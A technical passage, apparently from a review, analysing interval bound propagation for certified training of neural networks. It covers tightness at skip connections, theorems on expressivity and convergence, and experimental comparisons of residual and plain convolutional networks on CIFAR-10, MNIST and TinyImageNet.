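Halving the weights does not make the bounds tighter relative to the true range, though. In the CNN-Cert example, with x in [−1, 1] and a branch that computes −x/2, IBP gives the block a width of 3 instead of 1. After halving, IBP gives 1.5 instead of 0.5, which is still three times too wide. If the branch computes +x/2 instead, the output is 1.5x and both widths are 3, so IBP is exact. The skip connection loosens the bounds only when the branch partly or fully cancels the input. Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019), in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks*, illustrate the extreme case with x − x, which is always 0, although IBP gives [−1, 1] for x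 in [0, 1].

In a layer with many neurons, IBP loses much less precision over a single block than this example suggests. Suppose the branch is one linear layer with matrix A, and let I be the identity matrix. The exact output widths are |I + A| times the input widths, while IBP gives (I + |A|) times the input widths. The two matrices differ only where a diagonal entry of A, the weight from a neuron to the same neuron in the output, is negative. In a 3×3 convolution over 64 channels, only one of a neuron's 576 weights is on the diagonal. For an input width of 1, the branch adds about 12 to the output width under Xavier initialization and the skip connection adds 1, while a typical negative diagonal weight makes IBP overestimate the width by about 0.04.

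More is lost when blocks follow each other. Two linear blocks in a row compute

(I + A₂)(I + A₁) = I + A₁ + A₂ + A₂A₁.

IBP takes the absolute values of A₁ and A₂ separately, so a positive weight in one matrix can't cancel a negative weight in the same position of the other. With 16 blocks of independent random weights, an entry in the sum of all the branch matrices is on average about a quarter as large as the sum of the absolute values of the corresponding entries, because 16 terms with random signs add up to about √16 times the size of one term. The bound is even looser for the product A₂A₁, which is all that a plain linear network computes. IBP is nearly exact at any depth for a residual network whose branches all start near zero, because the network is close to the identity. But such a network does little more than copy its input until training enlarges the branches.

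Linear relaxations such as CROWN and CNN-Cert avoid this loss because they add the coefficients of the two paths before they compute a range. In a network made only of linear layers, they multiply out all the matrices first and obtain the smallest correct box at any depth. With ReLUs, their error comes from the unstable neurons. The loss at a skip connection is therefore a property of IBP. It matters mainly during training, which usually relies on IBP, and doesn't affect a verifier that uses linear relaxations afterwards.

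### When IBP is exact

In a network with two linear layers, each route from an input to an output passes through one hidden neuron, and its product is the product of the two weights along it. Mao and colleagues show that IBP is exact for such a network if and only if, for every pair of input and output, no two routes have products with opposite signs. IBP was too loose in the two-input example y = h₁ + h₂ because the product from x₂ to y is +1 through h₁ and −1 through h₂.

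The same condition covers a residual block with two linear layers, because the skip connection is equivalent to extra hidden neurons that copy their inputs with weight 1. These neurons add a route from each input to the matching output, and the weights along that route have a product of +1. IBP is therefore exact only if no other route from an input to its matching output has a negative product.

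Networks with no negative weights always meet the condition, but they perform poorly. Other networks can meet it too, but it leaves them little freedom. If none of the weights involved is zero, an even number of the four entries of W₂W₁ that link any two inputs to any two outputs must be negative. A network with the outputs x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ breaks this rule because it has one negative entry. In a d × d matrix, one can choose only 2d − 1 signs freely, and these determine the rest. For d = 10, that is 19 of 100 signs. The conditions are even stricter for networks with more than two layers.

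This plausibly explains why IBP training reduces standard accuracy so much. Tightening the bounds pushes the weights towards these sign patterns, which rule out most of the functions the network could otherwise compute.

### Tightness before training

A randomly initialized network is far from meeting the sign condition. Take two linear layers with d hidden neurons between them and independent, normally distributed weights with mean zero. The exact width depends on a sum of d products with random signs, which grows in proportion to √d. IBP adds up the absolute values, and that sum grows in proportion to d. The ratio of the expected widths is

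τ(d) = √π Γ((d+1)/2) / (d Γ(d/2)) ≈ √(π/(2d)),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. Mao and colleagues evaluate this at d = 500, about the size of CNN7's hidden fully connected layer, and get 0.056. The IBP interval is then about 18 times as wide as it needs to be.

For a deeper linear network with L layers, the tightness is at most τ(d)^⌊L/2⌋, where d is now the width of the narrowest hidden layer. At width 500, this limit is 0.00018 for six layers and 3 × 10⁻¹³ for 20 layers. At initialization, adding depth therefore lowers the limit far more than adding width does. Widening the hidden layers from 500 to 1,000 neurons reduces τ(d) only from 0.056 to 0.040, while adding two layers of width 500 multiplies the limit by 0.056.

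Adding ReLUs changes the tightness values but not the pattern. About half of the neurons are off for any given input, so the sums have about half as many terms, and the tightness of a two-layer network with wide layers is √2 times as high as without ReLUs. Simulations on MNIST gave ratios of 1.417 for a fully connected network and 1.423 for a convolutional one, close to the predicted 1.414.

The standard deviation of the weights does not appear in the formula for τ(d). Multiplying all the weights of a linear layer by 0.1 shrinks both the exact width and the IBP width to a tenth, so their ratio stays the same. IBP initialization therefore makes the intervals narrower but not tighter. It doesn't directly help certification. In a ReLU network without bias terms, the same rescaling also shrinks the gaps between the correct logit and the others to a tenth, so IBP certifies exactly the same images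 as before. IBP initialization helps by starting training from a manageable loss. Mao and colleagues confirmed the difference between narrower and tighter intervals by measuring tightness and IBP loss under IBP initialization. As they added layers, tightness fell exponentially, but the loss improved slightly.

These initialization formulas are for random weights with mean zero, so they don't cover residual networks, whose skip connections have a fixed weight of 1. The exponential fall with depth is therefore a result about plain networks, and it can't be applied to a residual network by counting its layers.

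### What training does to tightness

Training with IBP can greatly increase tightness. Finding the optimal box for a ReLU network takes too much computation to do routinely, so Mao and colleagues use a local version of tightness, which compares how fast the optimal and IBP boxes grow near radius zero. On a small MNIST network, it differed from the true value by no more than about 0.5% at radii up to 0.05. On a four-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, adversarial training with PGD gave a tightness of 0.001 and IBP training gave 0.803. At 8/255, the values were 0.007 and 0.977.

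Training can therefore overcome the loose bounds at initialization, at least in small plain networks. However, the tightest bounds do not give the highest certified accuracy. At 2/255 on the same network, SABR reached a certified accuracy of 57.7% with a tightness of only 0.182, compared with 51.3% certified accuracy for IBP.

A theorem in the same work explains the direction of the change under narrow conditions. For a linear network that meets them, a small gradient step that reduces the extra loss (the IBP loss minus the ordinary loss) never reduces tightness. One condition is that tightness is the same for every pair of input and output. Another is that a change in the weights has a much smaller relative effect on the exact widths than on the IBP widths. How much smaller depends on the network, but a ratio of one to five is enough if an exact output interval is never wider than the input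 intervals. The conditions apply to the network at a given moment, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that they hold throughout training.

### Why a trained network needs width

Mao and colleagues use a theorem about compression to argue against preferring narrow networks, even if extra width lowers tightness at initialization. Images of d pixel values often vary in only k independent ways, with k much smaller than d. A linear layer with k neurons can then compress the images, and a second linear layer can reconstruct them perfectly.

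Compression and reconstruction widen the boxes around the images. For a random choice of the k directions and large d, the reconstructed IBP box is about 0.64k times as wide as the original, and even the smallest correct box is about 0.8√k times as wide. With k = 100, these factors are about 64 and 8. The boxes grow because they allow every pixel to change independently, including in ways that no real image varies, and the compression mixes all of these changes together. A layer with d neurons can copy its input without widening the box.

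A classifier doesn't have to reconstruct its input, so the theorem is only indirect evidence about classification. It agrees with the paper's experiments, in which wider versions of CNN7 usually had higher certified accuracy. It also slightly favours residual networks, since a skip connection copies its input at full width as long as the block doesn't change the input's size. The growth then comes from adding the branch.

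### What interval-certified networks can represent

The difficulties so far concern particular weights, and in one sense better weights always exist. Baader and colleagues prove that for any continuous function on a bounded, closed region and any error δ, some ReLU network approximates the function and has IBP bounds within δ of the function's true minimum and maximum on every box in the region.

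The proof constructs such a network:

1. Cut the function horizontally into thin slices of height δ/2 or less.
2. Lay a fine grid over the input region. For each slice, find the rectangles of the grid on which the function lies above the slice.
3. For each of these rectangles, build a small network that outputs 1 inside the rectangle and falls to 0 before it reaches the next grid points.
4. Add up the small networks that belong to a slice, and cut the total off at 1.
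5. Add up the slices.

The cut-off in step 4 keeps the bounds tight because it holds each slice's output between 0 and 1, however loose the intervals inside the slice become. The error from a slice therefore can't exceed the slice's height, and at most four slices contribute to the error on any box.

One consequence is that every trained network has an equally accurate counterpart that IBP can certify about as well as a complete verifier certifies the original. If certified training fails to find this counterpart, either the network being trained is too small or the optimizer has failed. But every network that anyone could build may be too small. For CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 values, the small network for one rectangle would need 18,431 ReLUs in 15 layers. A grid with only three points per value would have 3 to the power of 3,072 points.

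*Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues, 2020) extends the theorem to nearly all common activation functions and shows that the computation it requires is unavoidable in general. The proof considers the problem of estimating the range of a network whose outputs lie between 0 and 1. This is trivial if an error of one half is allowed, because the answer "exactly one half" is always close enough, but for any smaller error it is harder than the NP-complete problems, under a standard assumption of complexity theory. A fast way to convert any network into an equivalent one with precise interval bounds would also give a fast way to estimate its range, so under the same assumption no efficient general conversion exists. This holds for all networks built from sums, constant multiples and activation functions, including residual networks.

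For some functions, IBP also can't be exact on every input region, whichever network computes them. A simple example is |x|. The obvious network for it computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and on [−1, 1] IBP gives [0, 2] instead of [0, 1]. Other networks give tighter bounds, but none gives exact bounds on every interval. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2024) describes this limit for some convex, piecewise linear functions of a single variable, a class that includes |x|.

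The general result comes from Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*. They prove that IBP must be imprecise somewhere whenever a network gives the same output for two different inputs. If a network maps both −1 and 1 to 0, for example, there is a smaller interval strictly between −1 and 1 for which the IBP output still contains 0. They then apply this to a dataset of three points on a line, with a negative label at −2, a positive label at 0 and a negative label at 2. Neighbouring points are 2 apart, so a perfect classifier would be robust at every radius below 1. The proof that IBP can't certify this has three steps:

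1. If the classifier is robust at every radius below 1, its output is positive between −1 and 1 and negative just outside, so it must be exactly 0 at −1 and at 1.
2. There is then an interval strictly between −1 and 1 whose IBP output contains 0.
3. This interval fits inside a box of radius less than 1 around the middle point. IBP can't prove that the output is positive on that box, although it is.

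Ordinary ReLU networks with one hidden layer can classify these points with full robustness, so the limit comes entirely from IBP. The limit applies to ReLU networks of every shape, and Mirman and colleagues name residual networks among them. Under their definition, a network can duplicate values, process them in parallel and add the results, and a residual block uses only these operations.

This result is consistent with the approximation theorem. It shows that no single network can be certified with IBP at every radius below 1, but for any fixed radius below 1, such as 0.99, a large enough network can satisfy IBP. Certified training uses fixed radii, so the three-point result doesn't rule out success at 8/255 or any other customary radius. It also applies equally to all architectures, so it gives no reason to prefer CNN7 to a residual network.

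A second theorem in the same work depends on depth. It concerns points spaced 2 apart on a line, with alternating labels. If there are at least ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 points, no network with a single hidden layer, however wide, can be certified robust on all of them with IBP at a radius α of at most 1. At α = 0.5, nine points are enough to make this impossible. In such a network, a neuron that switches on along the line stays on for all points further in that direction. To go up and down repeatedly, the function has to cancel old slopes with new ones, but IBP adds up their absolute values. Near one end of the line, the total becomes so large that the output interval for a point includes 0. A second hidden layer removes this limit in principle. CNN7 already has six hidden layers, so the theorem gives no reason to make it deeper.

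### When IBP training converges

Training may fail to find a suitable network even when one exists. *On the Convergence of Certified Robust Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) proves that training succeeds in one simplified case. The network has one hidden layer of ReLUs and separates two classes. Training changes only the hidden layer, while the output weights keep their random starting values of 1 or −1. Gradient descent takes infinitely small steps. The theorem also assumes that no two training inputs can become parallel vectors within the permitted perturbations.

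If the perturbation radius is small enough and the hidden layer wide enough, IBP training reaches zero robust error on the training set with high probability. IBP then certifies every training example, so it no longer underestimates robustness on that set.

The limit on the radius is extremely strict. For N training examples with d values each, it is at most of the order

δ²λ₀² / (d^2.5 × N³),

where δ is the permitted probability of failure and λ₀ measures how differently the individual examples affect the weights. With the dimensions of CIFAR-10 (d = 3,072 and N = 50,000), dividing by d^2.5 × N³ alone contributes a factor of about 10⁻²³. The theorem leaves its constants open, so this isn't a usable value for the radius, but it is very far from 8/255.

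Above the radius limit, the theorem gives no guarantee for any width, whereas in comparable theorems about ordinary training, enough width is sufficient. The limit may reflect a real weakness of IBP training or only a weakness of the proof. The paper describes it as a possible limitation. In practice, IBP training works at much larger radii than the theorem allows, so the limit probably comes at least partly from the proof.

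### Trained residual networks

None of these theorems describes a residual network after training. The results on representation include residual networks, but they concern which weights exist, whether or not training finds them. The convergence theorem covers a network with only one trained layer and no skip connection. The theorem about rising tightness covers only linear networks, and its conditions are hard to check even for those.

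To meet the sign condition in a linear residual block, training would have to remove or outweigh the negative routes from each neuron to its own copy, as well as the conflicting routes that a plain network also has. This extra requirement is a handicap only if the branch needs to subtract from its input rather than add to it. Experiments are needed to determine which it needs to do when a residual network learns to classify images under an IBP loss.

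## Residual and plain networks trained with the same interval methods

Between 2018 and 2021, four studies trained both residual and plain networks for certification and published error rates for each. These rates show which networks had more certified images, but not whether the branches of a trained residual network add to their input or cancel it, so the theoretical question stays open. The earliest study used linear bounds instead of intervals, and the other three used IBP for all or most of the network.

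### Extending certified training to skip connections

In 2017, Eric Wong and Zico Kolter published a method that trains on linear bounds similar to CROWN's. It handled only plain networks, and the computation it required grew with the square of the number of hidden neurons. In *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (2018), Wong, Metzen and colleagues removed both limitations.

The method computes a lower bound on the margin, which is the correct logit minus a wrong one. It starts at the output, where the margin has a coefficient of +1 on the correct logit and −1 on the wrong one, and rewrites the margin in terms of earlier and earlier layers:

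1. At a linear layer with matrix W, multiply the coefficients by the transpose of W. This step is exact.
2. At a ReLU, keep the coefficient if the neuron is always on and set it to zero if the neuron is always off. If the neuron is unstable, with bounds l and u, multiply the coefficient by u/(u − l). If the coefficient is negative, also subtract an allowance for the error of this approximation.
3. At the input, evaluate the expression at the unaltered image and subtract ε times the sum of the absolute coefficients. An attacker who shifts every pixel by ε can't reduce the expression by more than that.

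For an unstable neuron with bounds −1 and 3, the multiplier is 3/4, and the allowance is 0.75 times the size of the coefficient.

To handle a skip connection, the method propagates the coefficients at the end of a block back along both paths and adds them at the block's input. As with CNN-Cert, this addition is exact, so a skip connection never loosens this kind of bound.

The heavy computation came from the sums of absolute coefficients. Each ReLU has its own bounds l and u, and each bound requires such a sum. Computing the sums exactly means passing a separate vector through the network for every input pixel and every unstable neuron. Wong and colleagues instead estimate them with random numbers from the Cauchy distribution, which has a peak at zero and very heavy tails. Suppose the coefficients are 3 and −4. Multiplying each by an independent Cauchy number and adding the products gives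 another Cauchy number that is 7 times as spread out, where 7 is the sum of the absolute coefficients. Half of all such results have an absolute value below 7, so the median absolute value of many draws estimates the sum. With a fixed number of draws (50 in most of the experiments), the computation grows only in proportion to the number of neurons.

In a test on a single convolutional layer, the exact computation ran out of memory at roughly 50,000 hidden neurons, while the estimate took less than a second for 4.2 million. An estimate can't serve as a proof, so the method uses it only in training and computes the exact bound at test time. Training on estimates gave a slightly higher verified error on a small MNIST network, 4.99% compared with 4.48% for exact training.

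The experiments also used cascades of networks. Training on the bounds pushes many weights to zero, which leaves part of a network unused. The first network in a cascade is trained on all the training images, and each later network is trained on the images that the earlier ones could not certify. At test time, the prediction comes from the first network that can certify its answer.

The CIFAR-10 results below are for a plain network with two convolutional layers, a plain network with four, and a residual network with four blocks.

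| Radius | Network | Hidden neurons | Verified error, one network | Verified error, cascade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Small plain | 6,244 | 52.75% | 39.35% |
| 2/255 | Large plain | 62,464 | 46.59% | 38.84% |
| 2/255 | Residual | 107,496 | 46.11% | 36.41% |
| 8/255 | Small plain | 6,244 | 79.25% | 71.71% |
| 8/255 | Large plain | 62,464 | 83.43% | 79.24% |
| 8/255 | Residual | 107,496 | 78.22% | 70.95% |

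The residual network was best in every comparison, but this is weak evidence that skip connections help. It was also the largest network, with 72% more hidden neurons than the large plain one, and it took 3.6 times as long to train. As a single network at 2/255, it led by only half a point. At 8/255, the large plain network did four points worse than the small one, so its training may have gone badly. The residual network's lead at 2/255 was clearer among cascades, but cascading raised the standard error, from 31.72% to 35.93% for the residual network. In a similar test with ℓ2 perturbations, the cascades of large plain and residual networks were nearly equal, at 41.36% and 41.44%.

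The training method soon turned out to matter more than the architecture. In the same year, Gowal and colleagues reported a certified error of 68.44% for a plain network trained with IBP at 8/255, almost ten points lower than the best single network in the table. Others had trouble reproducing that figure, but the 70.81% that later papers cite for IBP is still more than seven points lower than the error of that best network.

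### Very deep networks and overflowing bounds

Mirman, Singh and Vechev (2020), in *A Provable Defense for Deep Residual Networks*, trained the deepest networks of the four studies. These include ResNet-34, a standard 34-layer residual network, and DenseNet-100, which has 99 layers. In a DenseNet, each layer within a block receives the outputs of all earlier layers in the block.

In IBP, interval widths multiply from layer to layer, and in a network as deep as ResNet-18 they can exceed the largest number the computer can store before they reach the output, leaving no usable loss to train on. CNN7 mostly avoids this problem. When Mirman and colleagues applied an ordinary IBP schedule to SkipNet-18, an 18-layer network with only a few skip connections, the network reached an accuracy of 10.2%, about the same as guessing.

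One of their remedies is to make the bounds more precise at chosen places. They describe each neuron's range by a centre, an error of its own, and errors it shares with other neurons. IBP uses only the centre and the neuron's own error. Shared errors preserve cancellations. In the earlier example with h₁ = x₁ + x₂ and h₂ = x₁ − x₂, the error from x₂ has a plus sign in h₁ and a minus sign in h₂, so it cancels in their sum and the bound is exact.

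Each shared error adds one number per neuron to the computation, so keeping one for every neuron is impractical in a large network. A correlation layer therefore converts only some neurons' own errors into shared ones, for example those of the 32 neurons with the highest upper bounds. A decorrelation layer later converts the least important shared errors back by adding their absolute values to the neurons' own errors. Both layers change the bounds but not the network's output.

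These layers helped a little on ResNet-Tiny, a residual network with 12 layers. With one training scheme, they raised certified accuracy from 17.7% to 19.6% and the time per epoch from 130 to 220 seconds. A version that tracked more shared errors took 345 seconds per epoch and reached only 19.2%. With ordinary IBP training, the layers didn't help, as certified accuracy was 19.2% with them and 19.6% without.

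Another remedy is a loss on an intermediate layer, where the bounds haven't overflowed yet. An intermediate layer has no correct class, so this loss measures how much the neurons' intervals overlap. For neuron i with bounds lᵢ and uᵢ, it uses two quantities:

- the largest uⱼ − lᵢ among all neurons j whose lower bound is no higher than lᵢ
- the largest uᵢ − lⱼ among all neurons j whose upper bound is no lower than uᵢ

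The loss is the average of these quantities over the layer. Neuron j can be neuron i itself, so neither quantity can be smaller than the width of neuron i's own interval. The loss therefore can't fall unless the intervals are narrow. The weight on the loss drops to zero later in training. On SkipNet-18, this loss and the correlation layers together raised standard accuracy from 28.5% to 29.5% but lowered certified accuracy from 20.5% to 18.5%.

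ResNet-18, ResNet-34 and DenseNet-100 needed neither remedy inside the network. They used only a correlation layer just before the output, which every network in the study had, and a training scheme that starts from single points in the permitted region and gradually grows boxes around them. Mirman and colleagues suggest that skip connections made this possible, because the short paths through the network act as a small network that is easy to certify, and training can bring in the branches later as long as they don't loosen the bounds too much. This explanation fits the earlier calculation that IBP is nearly exact on a residual network whose branches are close to zero.

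The results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 were nevertheless poor, even compared with much smaller plain networks in the same study:

| Network | Type | Hidden neurons | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvSmall | Plain | 4,852 | 42.6% | 24.9% |
| ConvLargeIBP (similar to CNN7) | Plain | 229,576 | 46.2% | 27.2% |
| ResNet-Tiny | Residual | 312,000 | 40.2% | 23.2% |
| SkipNet-18 | Few skip connections | 558,000 | 28.4% | 21.2% |
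| ResNet-18 | Residual | 558,000 | 32.3% | 22.3% |
| ResNet-34 | Residual | over 700,000 | 35.1% | 19.5% |
| DenseNet-100 | Dense | over 700,000 | 36.4% | 21.9% |
| ResNet-Large | Residual | 640,000 | 38.1% | 3.0% |

ConvSmall, with fewer than 5,000 hidden neurons, had higher standard and certified accuracy than every network with skip connections. The exact gaps mean little because the training schemes differed between networks and the verifier used only IBP for DenseNet-100 because of its size. But these results give no evidence that more depth improves certified accuracy.

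Comparing SkipNet-18 with ResNet-18 comes closest to testing skip connections alone. Both have the same number of hidden neurons and about 15 million weights, but ResNet-18 has a skip connection around every pair of convolutions. Its certified accuracy was 1.1 points higher and its standard accuracy 3.9 points higher. Its training scheme was slightly different, so this is only a hint that skip connections help once a network is deep.

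ResNet-Large fits the idea about short paths, but only weakly. All its skip paths contain a small convolution, so none of them copies its input unchanged, and its shortest path is longer than any other network's. However, Mirman and colleagues stopped its training after 100 epochs because each epoch took almost nine minutes. ResNet-Tiny has the same kind of skip path and did best of the residual networks.

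### Four architectures in one library

Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020) introduced the auto_LiRPA library in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* and used it to train four architectures by the same method, an extension of CROWN-IBP. The original CROWN-IBP computes a linear bound at the output for each class, which is impractical for the 200 classes of TinyImageNet. Xu and colleagues instead treat the loss itself as the network's output, a technique they call loss fusion. The loss is a single number, so one bound is enough for any number of classes.

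| Dataset and radius | Network | Standard error | Error under attack | Verified error | Verified error, IBP training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN7 | 53.71% | 64.31% | 66.62% | 69.56% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | DenseNet | 56.03% | 65.09% | 67.57% | 69.59% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide-ResNet | 53.89% | 64.42% | 67.77% | 70.04% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | ResNeXt | 53.85% | 64.16% | 68.25% | 70.41% |
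| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN7 | 78.42% | 80.96% | 87.31% | 87.96% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | DenseNet | 77.96% | 80.52% | 85.44% | 86.87% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide-ResNet | 72.18% | 79.48% | 84.14% | 85.15% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | ResNeXt | 78.58% | 79.80% | 86.95% | 87.70% |

On CIFAR-10, CNN7 had the lowest verified error under both training methods. But the errors of CNN7, the Wide-ResNet and the ResNeXt under attack were within 0.3 points of each other, and the ResNeXt's was the lowest. The gap between error under attack and verified error was 2.3 points for CNN7, 3.4 for the Wide-ResNet and 4.1 for the ResNeXt. The residual networks may therefore have been about as robust as CNN7 but harder to certify, as one would expect if skip connections loosen the bounds. The pattern is much weaker with pure IBP training, where the gaps range from 2.5 to 2.9 points, so I would not put much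 weight on it.

The order was different on TinyImageNet, where CNN7 had the highest verified error, 3.2 points above the Wide-ResNet. But the Wide-ResNet took 636 seconds per epoch and 39 GB of graphics memory to train, compared with 163 seconds and 10.6 GB for CNN7. The study gives one result per network, so it's unclear how much these figures would vary between runs. Xu and colleagues also trained a Wide-ResNet on the reduced ImageNet and got a verified error of 91.27%, but they trained no plain network there for comparison.

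### Repeated runs in 2021

Shi and colleagues provide the best evidence, because they repeated their MNIST and CIFAR-10 runs, five times for CNN7 and three times for each residual network. They trained all three architectures with ordinary IBP, CROWN-IBP with loss fusion, and their own improved IBP. Besides the new initialization and batch normalization, the improved version adds two penalties that fade to zero as the radius grows to its target. The first applies when a layer's average interval is more than twice as wide as the input's. The second keeps the contributions of always-on and always-off neurons roughly balanced.

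The table gives verified errors as percentages, with the standard deviation across runs where there were several. All networks have batch normalization after every layer.

| Dataset, radius and epochs | Method | CNN7 | Wide-ResNet | ResNeXt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.4, 70 epochs | IBP | 12.03 ± 0.09 | 12.93 ± 0.17 | 15.36 ± 0.94 |
| | CROWN-IBP | 12.04 ± 0.22 | 13.10 ± 0.15 | 15.24 ± 0.78 |
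| | Improved IBP | 11.03 ± 0.13 | 11.76 ± 0.07 | 13.43 ± 0.17 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255, 70 epochs | IBP | 69.88 ± 0.10 | 69.77 ± 0.32 | 71.19 ± 0.21 |
| | CROWN-IBP | 71.29 ± 0.19 | 71.82 ± 0.30 | 72.50 ± 0.20 |
| | Improved IBP | 68.81 ± 0.24 | 68.71 ± 0.29 | 70.62 ± 0.59 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255, 160 epochs | IBP | 67.01 ± 0.29 | 67.45 ± 0.21 | 68.28 ± 0.15 |
| | CROWN-IBP | 69.67 ± 0.38 | 70.07 ± 0.42 | 71.26 ± 0.11 |
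| | Improved IBP | 65.58 ± 0.32 | 65.91 ± 0.14 | 66.91 ± 0.40 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255, 80 epochs | IBP | 82.84 | 83.17 | 87.10 |
| | CROWN-IBP | 83.35 | 83.08 | 86.43 |
| | Improved IBP | 82.36 | 82.75 | 85.78 |

With improved IBP and 160 epochs on CIFAR-10, CNN7 beats the Wide-ResNet by 0.33 points, about one standard deviation of the CNN7 runs. The standard error of this difference is about 0.16 points, but with so few runs the gap could still be chance (a t-test gives a p-value of about 0.09). CNN7 also leads by about 0.4 points under the other two methods, so there may be a small real difference at this training length. After 70 epochs, though, the Wide-ResNet leads by 0.1 points under both versions of IBP, which is well within the variation between runs.

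The other gaps on these two datasets are too large to be due to chance. On CIFAR-10, the ResNeXt is 1.33 points behind CNN7 after 160 epochs, or about five standard errors. On MNIST, the Wide-ResNet is 0.73 points behind, or about ten standard errors, and the ResNeXt is 2.40 points behind, or about twenty.

TinyImageNet had only one run per setting. CNN7 leads the Wide-ResNet by 0.39 points in the table, where the radius grew over 20 epochs. When it grew over 10 epochs, the two were nearly level, at 82.45% and 82.49%. This change in schedule moved the Wide-ResNet's error under CROWN-IBP by 0.57 points, so the 0.39-point lead is very weak evidence that CNN7 is better. The ResNeXt is more than three points behind under either schedule.

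On CIFAR-10, CNN7's best run had a verified error of 65.03%, compared with 65.72% for the Wide-ResNet's best run, a gap twice as large as the one between their averages. But CNN7 was trained five times and the Wide-ResNet three, and the best result tends to improve with more runs.

Training choices also matter more than the choice between these two networks. With ordinary IBP, training CNN7 for 160 epochs instead of 70 reduced its verified error by 2.9 points, and switching to improved IBP reduced it by another 1.4 points. A Wide-ResNet with improved IBP is better than a CNN7 with ordinary IBP.

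The choice of verifier could also matter, since all these errors come from IBP bounds alone. When Gowal and colleagues checked their plain CIFAR-10 network at the same radius with a more exact solver, its verified error fell by about half a point. That drop is larger than the gap between CNN7 and the Wide-ResNet, so a complete verifier could reverse their order if it lowered one network's verified error more than the other's.

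### Differences other than skip connections

These results don't isolate the effect of skip connections, because the networks also differ in their filters and numbers of neurons, and the ResNeXt splits its convolutions into two groups. The comparison is also a weak test of depth, because the Wide-ResNet has three blocks with two main convolutions each, which gives it about as many convolutional layers as CNN7. All three networks end with the same hidden layer of 512 neurons, which ordinary residual networks don't have.

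Removing the average pooling made the Wide-ResNet even more like CNN7. The near-tie on CIFAR-10 is therefore between CNN7 and a shallow residual network that Shi and colleagues had adapted to certified training. A standard ResNet-50 could do much worse, or it could benefit from skip connections in ways a three-block network can't.

The training settings may also favour CNN7. Shi and colleagues used the same optimizer and learning rate for all three networks and tested different penalty weights only on CNN7. Shared settings keep the comparison simple, but the best settings for a plain network may not be the best for a residual one.

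Loose bounds are probably only part of the reason for the ResNeXt's poor results on TinyImageNet. With improved IBP, it also classified unaltered images worse than CNN7, with a standard error of 78.91% compared with 74.29%. Its blocks were very narrow on this dataset, and the network may have been too small for 200 classes. Ordinary training of the same two networks would help to separate the effect of limited capacity from that of loose bounds.

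The Wide-ResNet's clear lead on TinyImageNet in 2020 had disappeared by 2021, which is hard to explain for the same reason. To save training time, Shi and colleagues used a Wide-ResNet one-fifth the size of the one Xu and colleagues used. They also added the missing batch normalization layers, removed the pooling and trained for 80 epochs instead of 800. Between the two studies, CNN7's verified error fell by 5.0 points, and the Wide-ResNet's fell by 1.4 points despite its smaller size. The large Wide-ResNet might have kept its lead with the newer training method, but neither study tested that combination.

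None of the four studies ran a proper test of skip connections, which would train the same network with and without them and keep the convolutions, the number of neurons and the schedule the same. Such a test would also need several runs of each version, and several depths because skip connections are mainly meant to help deep networks.

### Newer training methods

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to train residual networks with SABR, MTL-IBP or a similar method, although a small one could easily have been missed. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* describes the earlier methods it reviews, including MTL-IBP, as training standard feed-forward ReLU networks. It contrasts these networks with ones that have a built-in Lipschitz limit, so the description alone doesn't rule out skip connections.

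The newer methods don't require a plain network. De Palma adds distillation to SABR, MTL-IBP and IBP-R, which is adversarial training with a penalty on loose ReLU approximations. In distillation, a network also learns from another network that is already trained. In principle, distillation works with any certified training method for ReLU networks, and residual networks are usually ReLU networks.

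The older results may be a poor guide to how these methods would perform, especially at small radii. The three later studies all compared networks on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255, the radius at which tight IBP bounds matter most. At 2/255, MTL-IBP gives the IBP loss very little weight, and branch and bound provides most of the precision after training. IBP's extra looseness at skip connections might then do less harm in training. But a residual network with many unstable neurons might take too long to verify.

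A fair comparison of architectures would also have to tune each network separately and rule out differences in code as the cause of the results. Kaulen and colleagues retrained the best published settings of four methods in their own code to check that their improvements didn't come from the code.

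## Changing depth and width in plain convolutional networks

The studies that compared residual networks with CNN7 changed the skip connections, the filters and the number of neurons at once. Experiments that change only the depth or only the width of a plain network are easier to interpret. Mao and colleagues ran both kinds to test their theory of tightness.

### From 3 to 13 layers

In the depth experiment, plain convolutional networks with 3 to 13 layers were trained with IBP on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation radius of 2/255. The share of training images that IBP could certify rose with depth up to seven layers, the depth of CNN7, and then fell.

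Accuracy on training images is a poor measure of a classifier's usefulness, but it helps explain why a network does badly. A larger network can do worse on test images because it has memorized the training images or because training failed to find good weights, and test accuracy alone can't distinguish the two. Memorizing can only raise training accuracy, so the fall in training accuracy beyond seven layers means that the deeper networks fitted their training data worse, even by the measure that IBP training tries to improve.

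In principle, the deeper networks could have fitted the training data just as well. A plain layer can copy its input if each neuron gives weight 1 to the neuron in the same position and weight 0 to all others. The inputs come from a ReLU and are never negative, so the next ReLU doesn't change them or the intervals that IBP computes for them. A 13-layer network could therefore match the seven-layer one exactly by using six of these copying layers, provided they have enough neurons. Kaiming He and colleagues made the same argument about plain networks with 20 and 56 layers. In both cases the likely problem is that training doesn't find the solution, but with IBP the decline starts at a depth that ordinary training handles easily.

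Mao and colleagues point out that the peak matches the popularity of CNN7. This match may be partly circular, because they used the initialization, penalties and type of schedule that Shi and colleagues had developed largely on CNN7. They list only one schedule for CIFAR-10, in which the radius grows for 80 epochs and training continues for 80 more. A 13-layer network might need the radius to grow more slowly.

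### From half to 16 times the width

To test width, Mao and colleagues trained versions of CNN7 with 0.5 to 16 times the usual width. Certified accuracy on the training images rose with every increase, but by less each time. Doubling the number of filters in every layer roughly quadruples the weights and computation in most convolutions, because each filter also has twice as many inputs. Making the network 16 times as wide multiplies both by about 256.

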